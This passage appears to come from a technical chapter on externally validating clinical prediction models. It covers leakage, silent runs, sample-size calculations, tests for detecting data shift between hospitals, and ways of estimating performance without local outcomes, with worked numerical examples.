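Selecting features on data that includes the test patients does the most harm in omics, where there are far more variables than patients. If 5,000 genes have nothing to do with the outcome and an analyst keeps those that differ between patients with and without it at the 1% significance level, about 50 will pass by chance. If the analyst included the test patients in this selection, the 50 genes will separate the outcome groups in the test set too, and the model will seem to work. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* reports that this mistake probably inflated the results of a published gene-expression model. The paper's own validation study had contained the same mistake, which a reviewer caught.

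Ramadan and colleagues tested how well variables recorded after an outcome can predict it. They predicted death in hospital using only the diagnostic codes from the same admission, which coders finalise after discharge. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976 and boosted trees reached 0.973. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome within an admission, 37 used diagnostic codes from that admission as inputs, although the documentation of the data warns against it.

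Testing at another hospital doesn't catch this leakage, because hospital B's coders also write "brain death" after the event. Testing on a later period doesn't catch it either. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (2021), Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos argue that leakage undermined a hypertension model whose developers had tested it on the following year's patients. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only values that the EHR had already stored at the time of the prediction. The time when a nurse took a blood sample doesn't show whether the result was available, since the result arrives later.

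Exclusions are harder to judge because they can raise or lower the model's measured performance. Dropping patients who have a missing laboratory value, or who fell ill before the model could score them, usually raises it by removing failures, such as the early Michigan cases for which Epic's sepsis model had no usable score. Dropping easy patients lowers it, as when a hospital tests the same model only on admitted patients. A useful check is whether staff could have applied the exclusion with what they knew at the time of prediction. Excluding patients who stayed less than three days fails this check if the model scores patients on the day of admission, but passes if it starts scoring on day three.

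### Silent runs

In a silent run, the model scores patients as they arrive, and a separate team stores the scores until the outcomes are known. The scores can't change treatment because clinicians don't see them. Of the five designs, only this one tests the live data feed, which can differ a good deal from the tidy records researchers use.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the difference at the University of Michigan. Their logistic regression used 8,070 yes/no inputs to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. After a year of silent scoring, they also extracted the same year's patients from the research database, which let them separate the effect of time from the effect of the data source:

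| Patients | Data source | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC rose by 0.005 with the passing of a year and fell by 0.016 with the switch to live data. Both changes are small, and the 95% interval for the total loss of 0.011 runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so chance could explain them. The evidence that the two data sources differed is much stronger. About 20% of the inputs disagreed in more than 1% of patient-days, and the live system failed to run on 10 days. Medication history mattered most. When Ötles and colleagues replaced its live values with those from the research database, the AUROC for the first half of the run rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

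The Brier scores suggest that the model was poorly calibrated, although Ötles and colleagues call its calibration fair. Only 0.7% of patients became infected, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. A score of 0.189 implies typical predictions of around 40%. The model could still rank patients, but nobody should have read its output as a probability.

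Silent runs can also find outright failures. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random 20% of the original data and 0.50 in the silent run, where it flagged every kidney. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC to about 0.85. That figure is slightly optimistic, since the team had used those patients to find the fault. The infants in the silent run were also younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. After the team retrained the model on both datasets, a second silent run gave an AUROC of about 0.91. A mismatch of units or codes could break a tabular model in the same way.

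During the run, the team should also record how often inputs are missing, how long the scores take to arrive, and how many patients are unlike any in the development data, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends. A silent run can't show whether the model saves time or improves decisions, because nobody acts on the scores.

### How many patients the test needs

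Riley and colleagues start from precision: the team decides how wide a confidence interval it can accept, then works back to the number of patients. The simplest case is O/E, the observed number of events divided by the number the model expected. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give the standard error of its logarithm as approximately

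SE(ln(O/E)) ≈ √((1 − p) / (n × p)),

where n is the number of patients and p is the frequency of the outcome. Since n × p is the number of events, a rare outcome requires many patients. At hospital B, where p is 5%, a test with 100 events needs 2,000 patients. The standard error is then √(0.95/100) = 0.097, and a model with an O/E of 1 would have a 95% interval from e^(−1.96 × 0.097) to e^(1.96 × 0.097), or about 0.83 to 1.21. If the model's average prediction is 5%, the true average risk could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1% to 6.1%.

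The same approach gives intervals for the calibration slope and the AUROC. The figures below assume that the model is perfectly calibrated at B, that its true AUROC is 0.80, and that the log-odds it predicts follow normal distributions with equal variance in patients with and without the outcome:

| Measure | 95% interval, 2,000 patients (100 events) | 95% interval, subgroup of 200 (10 events) | Patients needed for a given interval width |
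|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.83 to 1.21 | 0.55 to 1.83 | 7,300 for a width of 0.2 |
| Calibration slope | 0.81 to 1.19 | 0.40 to 1.60 | 3,200 for a width of 0.3 |
| AUROC | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 1,600 for a width of 0.1 |

A width of 0.2 for O/E is probably too strict when the outcome is rare, since it amounts to half a percentage point either way at B. Apart from O/E, the calibration slope needs the most patients, as it often does. In a worked example for a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, Riley and colleagues found that 347 patients were enough for the AUROC and 423 for O/E, but the slope needed 949. For a model of heart valve failure, which affected only 1.8% of patients, the slope needed 9,835 patients and 177 events.

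The common advice to collect at least 100 events is therefore only a starting point. The number of patients needed to estimate the slope also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. If B's patients are much alike, their predicted risks will be close together and the team will need more of them. The table assumes normal distributions, which Riley and colleagues use only as a last resort. They prefer the spread of predictions seen in the development study or a pilot. They also suggest simulating many tests of the planned size and plotting the calibration curves. In the COVID-19 example, curves from 949 patients differed by 5 to 15 percentage points across most risk levels, while curves from tests with 100 events differed by 20 to 25.

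The number of patients a team needs also depends on what it wants to rule out. In the label-shift version of the running example, A's model predicts an average risk of 12% at B, but the true average is 5%, so O/E is 0.42. Even 200 patients with 10 events would give an interval of about 0.23 to 0.76, which is entirely below 1 and so shows that the model overstates risk. Detecting a small loss of discrimination takes many more patients. For an outcome that occurs in 10% of patients and a target AUROC of 0.72, *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* calculates that 1,000 patients give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.063. Detecting a difference of 0.03 takes more than 4,500 patients.

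Subgroups need their own sample size calculation. If one patient in ten at B belongs to a particular group, 2,000 patients include only about 10 events from that group, and the table shows how little can be learned from so few. Reaching 100 events in the group would take 20,000 patients overall. The formulas give only the expected precision, and a particular sample can turn out worse. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing a sample size that has, say, a 90% chance of reaching the target width, while allowing for uncertainty about the model's true performance.

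If B has 500 eligible admissions a month, a silent run would take four months to reach 100 events and more than six to reach the target for the slope. Past records can supply that many patients at once, so it makes sense to use them for the main estimates of performance and a shorter silent run to check that the live feed delivers the same inputs.

### NIVPredict, a tabular foundation model tested inside a hospital

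Yu, Saffaran and colleagues (2026), in *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict*, took a tabular foundation model through several of these stages. NIVPredict uses TabPFN to predict whether non-invasive ventilation will fail, meaning that the patient needs a breathing tube or dies within seven days. It reads measurements from before the treatment and from one to two hours after it starts. Its context rows are 665 patients from a Brazilian trial. The team tested it by cross-validation on those patients, on 422 patients from Italy, Spain and the United States, and on 57 patients at a hospital trust in the English Midlands between December 2024 and November 2025:

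| Test patients | Patients (failures) | AUROC of NIVPredict | AUROC of updated HACOR, a bedside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, Brazil | 665 (254) | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| External, three countries | 422 (175) | 0.772 | 0.709 (269 patients with the necessary data) |
| In-hospital, England | 57 (15) | 0.858 | 0.693 |

The external result is the most informative. Performance was only 0.02 lower than in cross-validation, although the patients came from different countries and had a different mix of illnesses. The cross-validated figure may be slightly high, because the team appears to have chosen the inputs using all 665 patients before cross-validating on them. NIVPredict also did better than updated HACOR on the 269 external patients who had both scores, with an AUROC of 0.781.

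The English result is much less certain than it looks because the test included only 15 failures. Riley and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.97 for the AUROC, which includes both earlier results. The model caught 13 of the failures, and one more miss would have lowered its sensitivity by seven percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC partly to easier patients. Only 14 of the 57 were in intensive care, and the hospital often puts its riskiest patients straight onto a breathing tube, so they never enter the test. Updated HACOR was not the strongest comparison there, since SAPS II, a general severity score that is also one of NIVPredict's inputs, had an AUROC of 0.717.

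The test also falls short of a silent run. Clinicians entered the measurements into a web page that displays the prediction immediately, and Yu and colleagues don't report that the treating staff were blinded to it. If the staff saw the predictions, some may have become self-fulfilling, as in the ECMO example. The team describes the data as retrospective, which makes this less likely but also means the test shows little about scoring patients in real time. The hospital stage mainly showed that clinicians could use the tool.

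Yu and colleagues adjusted the predicted probabilities using the external patients, so only the 57 English patients can be used to check the calibration of the adjusted risks independently. With 15 failures in that group, even an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of exactly 1 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.54. Yu and colleagues call for prospective studies at several hospitals before anyone relies on the tool's performance.

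## Comparing patient data between hospitals before outcomes are known

Hospital B can extract its patients' inputs straight away, but the outcomes may take weeks to arrive, or months if somebody has to review charts. In the meantime, the team can compare B's inputs with A's to find differences in P(X), the distribution of recorded inputs. This often catches data-mapping mistakes before they affect a patient. It can't show whether patients with the same inputs face the same risk at both hospitals.

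To compare single variables, the team needs only counts and histograms for each column from A, which hospitals can usually share. Most tests of all the variables together need patient rows from both hospitals in one place. Black-box shift detection, which compares the model's outputs, needs only the list of predicted risks from A. A tabular foundation model comes with context rows from A, which can serve as the reference. The two samples should cover the same kinds of ward and the same moment in the patient's stay. Each patient should have only one row, because the tests assume that the rows are independent.

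### Columns, units, ranges and missing values

The team first matches every input of the model to a column at hospital B and writes down its unit, codes and time window. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) did this for two American intensive care datasets in *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift*. They fixed the prediction time at 24 hours in both and kept only the predictors recorded often enough in both. A team with a finished model can't simply drop a column. It has to find the variable elsewhere in the EHR, fill in a value, or ask the developers to refit the model without it.

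The team then compares the range of each variable at the two hospitals. Suppose the median creatinine is 0.9 at A and 80 at B. The ratio is 89, almost exactly the factor that converts mg/dL to µmol/L, so the team can fix the unit without a statistical test. Medians can miss errors that affect only some records. If one ward at B reports in a different unit from the rest, the overall median barely changes, but the histogram has a second peak.

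Missing values need a separate comparison before anyone fills them in. In the earlier lactate example, clinicians at A ordered the test for a quarter of patients, while B's protocol required it for everyone. Comparing the recorded values would mean comparing A's most worrying patients with all of B's, so lactate would look lower at B even if the two hospitals had identical patients. Automated tools can also flag a missing column as a changed one. In *Cardiovascular risk assessment enhanced by automated machine learning in a multi-phase study*, a drift check on an outside dataset flagged age, which did differ, and cardiovascular death, which the dataset lacked because nobody had followed the patients up.

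### Testing one variable at a time

For a continuous variable, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(z) be the share of a hospital's patients with a value of z or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two hospitals' curves:

D = max over z of |F_A(z) − F_B(z)|

If 60% of hospital A's patients have a lactate of 2 or lower and only 45% of hospital B's do, D is at least 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a D at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution.

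For categories, including "recorded" against "missing", the chi-squared test compares the observed counts O with the counts E that would be expected if both hospitals had the same proportions:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose 250 of 1,000 patients at hospital A have diabetes, and 300 of 1,000 at hospital B. The expected counts at each hospital are 275 with diabetes and 725 without, so X² = 2 × 25²/275 + 2 × 25²/725 = 6.3, and the p-value is 0.012.

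The diabetes result would be significant at the usual 0.05 level if diabetes were the only variable tested. With 50 variables and no real differences, testing each at 0.05 produces 2.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 92% if the variables are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the level by the number of tests. Each variable then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/50 = 0.001, which diabetes does not reach. The correction is conservative when variables are correlated, as laboratory values usually are, so it can miss real differences.

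A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. One common measure of size is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a variable into bins and compares the share of patients in each bin at A (a) and at B (b):

PSI = Σ (b − a) × ln(b / a)

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that a population stability index (PSI) of 0.1 to 0.25 indicates a moderate difference and anything above 0.25 a large one.

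### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing variables separately can miss a difference in how they combine. Suppose that at both hospital A and hospital B, 20% of patients have a high lactate and 20% have low blood pressure. At A these are the same patients, but at B no patient has both. Testing each variable separately would find no difference between the hospitals, although A has a group of very sick patients that B lacks.

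Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives two patients a similarity of 1 if their rows are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

The squared MMD is then

MMD² = (average similarity of pairs within A) + (average similarity of pairs within B) − 2 × (average similarity of pairs with one patient from each)

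If the two hospitals have the same distribution, patients from A are on average as similar to B's patients as to each other, and MMD² differs from zero only by chance. Suppose two patients at A have standardised lactate values of 0 and 1, and two at B have values of 2 and 3. A common choice for σ is the median distance between patients, which is 1.5 here. The similarity within each hospital is then 0.51, the average similarity between hospitals is 0.16, and MMD² = 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.70.

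A permutation test then checks whether MMD² is larger than expected by chance. The analyst pools the patients, reassigns the hospital labels at random many times, and recomputes MMD² each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give at least the original value. In this example, two of the six possible assignments give the original 0.70, so the p-value is 1/3, and four patients are too few to show whether the hospitals differ.

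Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has practical drawbacks. The variables need a common scale, or the one with the largest values dominates the distances. The number of patient pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of patients. The test also loses power as variables are added, and its single result doesn't show which variables differ.

### The domain classifier

A domain classifier can indicate whether patient data differ between hospitals A and B. The analyst combines the rows from both hospitals, removes the outcome, and labels each row 0 if it came from A and 1 if it came from B. The analyst then trains a model, often boosted trees, to predict this label on half of the patients and tests it on the other half. If the hospitals have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guessing. With 500 held-out patients from each hospital, guessing gives 500 correct answers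 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 550 correct answers have a p-value of about 0.002. When the samples differ in size, the AUROC is a better measure than accuracy, because if 90% of the rows come from A, a classifier that always predicts A is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Clinical epidemiologists call this a membership model. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* uses a logistic regression to predict whether a person belongs to the development sample, and treats an AUROC near 0.5 as a sign that the samples are similar. The model's inputs include the outcomes, which hospital B doesn't have yet.

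An AUROC of 0.5 means that this classifier found no difference between the hospitals, though a better one might. Around 0.7, the two patient groups overlap but their mix is clearly different. Above about 0.95, the classifier can identify the hospital for nearly every row, often because of an artefact, such as one laboratory rounding creatinine to one decimal place while the other uses two. The team then looks at the classifier's most important variables. If one dominates, they check its mapping, fix any error, and retrain the classifier, since a strong artefact can hide other differences.

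When a classifier trained to tell two sites apart has thousands of columns, its list of important variables becomes unreliable. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) reports a classifier with 5,873 treatment columns that told two intensive care environments apart with 87.2% accuracy. The paper warns that such a model can use many different signals and vary a lot between resamples of the same data. Refitting the classifier on several resamples shows which variables keep appearing, and only those are worth following up.

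A difference in a variable between hospitals can do much harm only if the variable also matters to the prediction model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* plots each input's standardized mean difference (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) against its odds ratio in the original model. A standardized mean difference above 0.1 or below −0.1 counts as large, as does an odds ratio of at least 1.5 or below 0.5. Variables that meet both thresholds deserve attention first.

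The classifier's output has a further use. Let c(x) be its probability that a patient with inputs x came from B, with n_A and n_B patients in the training data. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives the next step from Bayes' rule:

c(x) = n_B × p_B(x) / (n_A × p_A(x) + n_B × p_B(x))

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) leaves the ratio of the two terms in the denominator, and rearranging gives the density ratio:

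w(x) = p_B(x) / p_A(x) = (n_A / n_B) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

The density ratio, (n_A/n_B) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)), is how many times more common a patient with characteristics x is at hospital B than at hospital A. Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of patients from each hospital, and c(x) is the estimated probability that such a patient in the combined data came from B. With 4,000 patients from A and 1,000 from B, a patient with c(x) = 0.2 has a ratio of 1, and one with c(x) = 0.5 has a ratio of 4. An analyst can weight A's patients by this ratio to make them resemble B's.

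The weights are calculated from the classifier's predicted probabilities, so a classifier that ranks patients well but is badly calibrated gives wrong weights. The weights can also be very large. If the samples are the same size and c(x) is 0.99 for a patient from A, that patient gets a weight of 99. If some kinds of patient occur only at B, no weighting of A's patients can represent them.

### Black-box shift detection

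Black-box shift detection compares the model's predictions at the two hospitals, not the individual inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed it for label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Under label shift, the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, so the share of patients it flags can differ only if the outcome rate differs.

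This also requires that every outcome at B occurs at A, and that the model flags patients with and without the outcome at different rates. The team can then test for label shift by comparing only the model's predictions at the two hospitals, using a KS test for predicted risks or a chi-squared test for alerts. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, although a better one detects smaller changes.

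The same reasoning gives an estimate of the outcome rate at B:

outcome rate at B = (share flagged at B − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The alert in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and it flagged 230 of every 1,000 patients at B. The formula gives an outcome rate at B of (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 5%, which is correct. Lipton and colleagues later learned that epidemiologists had used such an estimator in 1966. The estimator needs many patients. With 500 at B, the 95% interval extends about six percentage points either way, from 0 to 11%.

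If the shift is not label shift, the estimate can be badly wrong. The single yes/no laboratory test from the first section shows what each method finds under the three pure shifts. The test is positive in 26% of patients at A, where the average predicted risk is 20%, and the true rate at B is 5% in every column:

| At hospital B | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-positive patients | 3.5% | 14% | 26% |
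| PSI of the test result | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0 |
| AUROC of an ideal domain classifier | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Average risk from A's model | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Outcome rate estimated by assuming label shift | −8% | 5% | 20% |

The detectors react most strongly to covariate shift, where the predicted risks are still right. Under label shift, the PSI is below the conventional cut-off of 0.1, although the average predicted risk is more than twice the true one. Under concept shift, no detector finds any difference, however many patients hospital B has, although the predicted risks are four times too high on average. The estimated outcome rate in the covariate-shift column is negative, which is impossible, so label shift can't be the explanation. The 20% estimate under concept shift looks plausible, so it doesn't rule out label shift.

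### How well the tests detect shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the first broad comparison of these methods. They altered two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, by adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class, and varied the number of shifted images available to the detector. All tests used a significance level of 0.05. The share of the simulated shifts that each method detected was:

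| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each raw input, with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the raw inputs | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| KS on the model's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |

In image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, comparing the model's outputs detected shifts best, even when the label-shift assumption didn't hold. To their surprise, testing each dimension separately with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which tests all dimensions together. The domain classifier was weak with few images because it needed half of them for training. Changes in the class mix were among the hardest shifts to detect, and comparing outputs caught only 7% of them with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

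These results apply only partly to hospital tables. An image classifier with ten classes has ten outputs to compare, while a model of one yes/no outcome produces a single risk, in which the effects of many input changes can cancel out. Pixels are also poor features to test separately, whereas each column of a hospital table has its own meaning.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested the approach on health records. They used 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals and trained a neural network on sequences of daily measurements to predict death within two weeks. After trying several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose one that applies MMD to the model's outputs. They then ran it on real differences between groups of patients:

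| Difference between the groups | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Male and female patients | No |
| Age groups under 65 | Yes, more strongly for younger patients |
| Patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals, used at academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, used at community ones | No |
| Switch to a high-sensitivity troponin test | No |
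| Changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests ordered | Yes |
| Before and during the COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but yes in April 2020 |

The hospital-type result depends on the direction of transfer because the detector uses the model's outputs, and each direction has a different model. Comparing the inputs alone would find the same difference either way. In the pandemic result, the shift appeared only in 14-day windows, which shows that pooling can hide a short disruption.

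The shifts that the detector flagged came with losses in performance. For the community model at academic hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or older. The change in BNP testing lowered the AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. But among younger patients at academic hospitals, the AUROC rose by 0.07 while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. That area depends on how common the outcome is, so part of the fall may reflect fewer deaths among younger patients. The main results describe losses only for shifts that the detector flagged, so they don't show how often it would miss a harmful one.

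Studies that compare model inputs directly tend to find many differences. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to 48 measurements in three intensive care datasets. Each pair of datasets differed on 18 to 29 of the measurements at p < 0.01. With so many differences, the tests give a team little help in deciding what to fix.

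### Why large samples always reject

The result of a test depends on the number of patients as well as on the size of the difference. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, show this with two hospitals in a public sepsis dataset. They compared 34 variables with Bonferroni-corrected KS tests and took the share of variables that differed as a drift score, drawing 100 batches of patients at each size:

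| Patients per batch | Variables flagged, same hospital | Variables flagged, other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 15.3% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 53.8% |

The hospitals were the same in every row, and only the number of patients changed. Afdideh and colleagues classify a batch as having minor drift once 30% of its variables are flagged. No batches of 100 patients reached that threshold, but 11% of batches of 200 and all batches of 500 did. A team that sets a threshold on the share of flagged variables therefore also has to fix the number of patients. The same-hospital column is worth copying because it shows how much of the score is ordinary variation. Comparing two different years at hospital A would be a stricter version of this comparison.

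The arithmetic of the KS test gives the general rule. With n patients at each hospital and a level of 0.001, the test rejects when D exceeds about 1.95 × √(2/n). If heart rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, the smallest difference in means that would typically reach this limit is:

| Patients at each hospital | D needed to reject | Difference in mean heart rate |
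|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 11 beats per minute |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.3 |

No two hospitals have exactly the same patients, so a statistical test for differences between them will reject if the samples are large enough. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares heart rates in one hospital's intensive care records from 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 and obtains p = 5 × 10⁻⁸, although it describes the shift in the mean as small. With two samples of 10,000 stays each, the test statistic of 5.45 would correspond to a standardized difference of 0.08, below the usual cut-off of 0.1. With 100 patients, a test could easily miss a difference of 10 beats per minute, so a test that doesn't reject is weak evidence that the hospitals are alike.

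A rejection means that the data differ, but the model may still perform just as well. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference even between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers had treated as a random split. The handwritten sixes differed (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), leaning slightly to the right in one set, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) warn in *When to Trust a PFN* that tests of this kind ignore the outcome and can therefore raise false alarms on benign shifts, where the inputs change but the model does no worse.

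Williams and colleagues trained boosted trees on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict admission, then tested the model on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. A domain classifier told the two periods apart with an AUROC of 0.701. This AUROC may be slightly high, since they built the classifier on the entire dataset and don't mention a held-out half. The presenting complaint had a PSI above 0.25 in all but one quarter, while the PSI for age stayed below 0.02 even though the mean age rose by 1.7 years.

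The admission model's AUROC was 0.860 in the training period and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its calibration got worse. The average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the forecast of daily admissions, almost exact at first, was later off by 7.4 beds on average. The input comparison gave the hospital a valid reason for concern, but the hospital couldn't have learned from it that the model would still rank patients well while its bed forecast became inaccurate.

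The domain classifier can still help the team decide which outcomes to collect first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining true labels for the cases it most confidently assigns to the new setting and checking the model on them. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the total sample. At hospital B, a clinician could review the charts of the 50 patients with the highest c(x). These patients are the least like A's, so the model would probably perform worse on them than on B's patients as a whole, and a good result would be more informative than a bad one.

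## Estimating the loss of performance without local outcomes

The tests in the previous section detect differences between two hospitals' patients, but they don't show whether a model will do worse at hospital B. Other methods estimate the model's performance at B, or test for a loss, using the trained model, labelled data from A's patients and the inputs of B's patients. Each method depends on an assumption about how the hospitals differ, and B's inputs alone can't confirm it.

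### Reweighting the development patients

Under covariate shift, A's patients can stand in for B's once they are mixed in the right proportions. The team takes patients from A who played no part in training the model and weights each one by the density ratio w(x), which it gets from the domain classifier. It then computes the model's performance with those weights:

estimated error rate at B = Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

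Here errorᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong about patient i and 0 if it was right. For the AUROC, each pair of patients counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

In the covariate-shift version of the example from the first section, the single yes/no laboratory test is positive in 26% of patients at A and 3.5% at B, so a test-positive patient from A gets a weight of 0.13 and a test-negative patient a weight of 1.30. Per 1,000 patients at A, the 180 test-positive patients with the outcome now count as 24, and the 20 test-negative patients with the outcome count as 26. Weighting lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.73, which equals the model's AUROC at B, so the team has found the loss without using any outcomes from B.

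Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead. Each patient with the outcome gets 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and each patient without it gets 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, where the 5% comes from the black-box estimate of B's outcome rate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, show that the same unlabelled data can fit both assumptions and that the two then give different error rates. Suppose 140 of every 1,000 patients at B test positive:

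| If the shift from A to B is | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate at B | 12% | 5% |
| Risk if positive | 69% | 32% |
| Accuracy of A's model, with an alert for positive patients | 93% | 90% |
| AUROC of A's model | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Observed / expected outcomes (O/E) | 1.0 | 0.42 |

The accuracy and AUROC barely depend on the assumption here, but the calibration depends on it completely. A team that assumed covariate shift would conclude that the predicted risks were right on average, when they might be more than double the true risks. Both columns are quick to compute, and if the model is unacceptable in both, the team has a good reason to stop before reviewing charts.

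Very large weights also make the estimate noisy. If a group makes up 1% of patients at A and 30% at B, a sample of 1,000 patients from A will have about 10 from that group. Each gets a weight of 30, so together they carry 30% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of the lost precision. Here it is about 105, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 105 unweighted patients.

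### Estimates from the model's own confidence

If a model is calibrated at B, the team can estimate its performance there from its predicted risks, which give the expected number of outcomes, a method called confidence-based performance estimation. Suppose the model gives 100 of B's patients a risk of 40% and the other 900 a risk of 5%. The team should expect 40 + 45 = 85 outcomes and an AUROC of 0.70. If the model raises an alert above 30%, the expected PPV is 40% and the expected sensitivity is 40/85 = 47%.

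The method cannot detect miscalibration at B because it assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated there. If every true risk at B were half the predicted risk, the PPV would be 20%, but the estimate would still be 40%. The Australian admission model in the previous section ranked patients slightly better over time while its bed forecasts drifted. A confidence-based estimate would have missed the drift, because the forecast is the sum of the predicted risks. Garg and colleagues also point out that deep networks calibrated on one source of data are rarely calibrated on another.

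Their own method, average thresholded confidence, drops the requirement that the confidence be calibrated. It has three steps:

1. For each held-out patient at A, compute a confidence score, such as the larger of the predicted risk and 1 minus that risk.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of A's patients below t equals the model's error rate at A. If the model is wrong for 10% of patients, t is the 10th percentile of confidence, say 0.65.
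3. Compute the share of B's patients below t. If it is 14%, the estimated error rate at B is 14%.

The threshold is chosen so that the estimate is right at A, even if the model is overconfident there. The method assumes that the same threshold also gives the right number of errors at B, which cannot be verified from B's inputs. Garg and colleagues found that it predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods, but they tested it on image and text benchmarks, not on tabular hospital data.

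Accuracy is also a poor target when the outcome is rare, because it is a poor guide to what clinicians would gain from the alerts. At hospital B, a model that predicts "no outcome" for everyone is 95% accurate. A predicted risk of 3% counts as a confident prediction, so the estimated accuracy rises if B has many low-risk patients, even if the model misses most of the few who become ill.

### Estimates from published summary statistics

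Sometimes the team has no patient rows from the other site, only a published table of averages. El-Hay and colleagues developed a method that weights the development patients so that their averages match the published ones, then computes the model's performance on the weighted patients. If 25% of patients at A have diabetes and the other site reports 30%, each patient with diabetes gets a weight of 1.2 and everyone else 0.93. Many sets of weights may match a whole table, and a natural choice is the set closest to equal weights.

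Weighting A's patients to match the published figures assumes that this also matches everything else that affects performance. The earlier example of lactate and blood pressure violates this assumption. The averages at the two sites already match, so every weight stays at 1, even though only A has patients with both problems. There may also be no weights that match the figures, for example if the average age at the new site is higher than the age of the oldest patient at A.

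Which statistics the table reports matters more than how many rows it has. If it covers only the inputs, the method relies on the assumption of covariate shift, as the density ratio does. If it gives the outcome rate and describes patients with and without the outcome separately, it provides some information about risk. With the single laboratory test, those figures fully determine the result, and the method would give the correct AUROC under all three kinds of shift. B can often produce such a table from an old audit before anyone has permission to share patient-level data.

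### Disagreement tests

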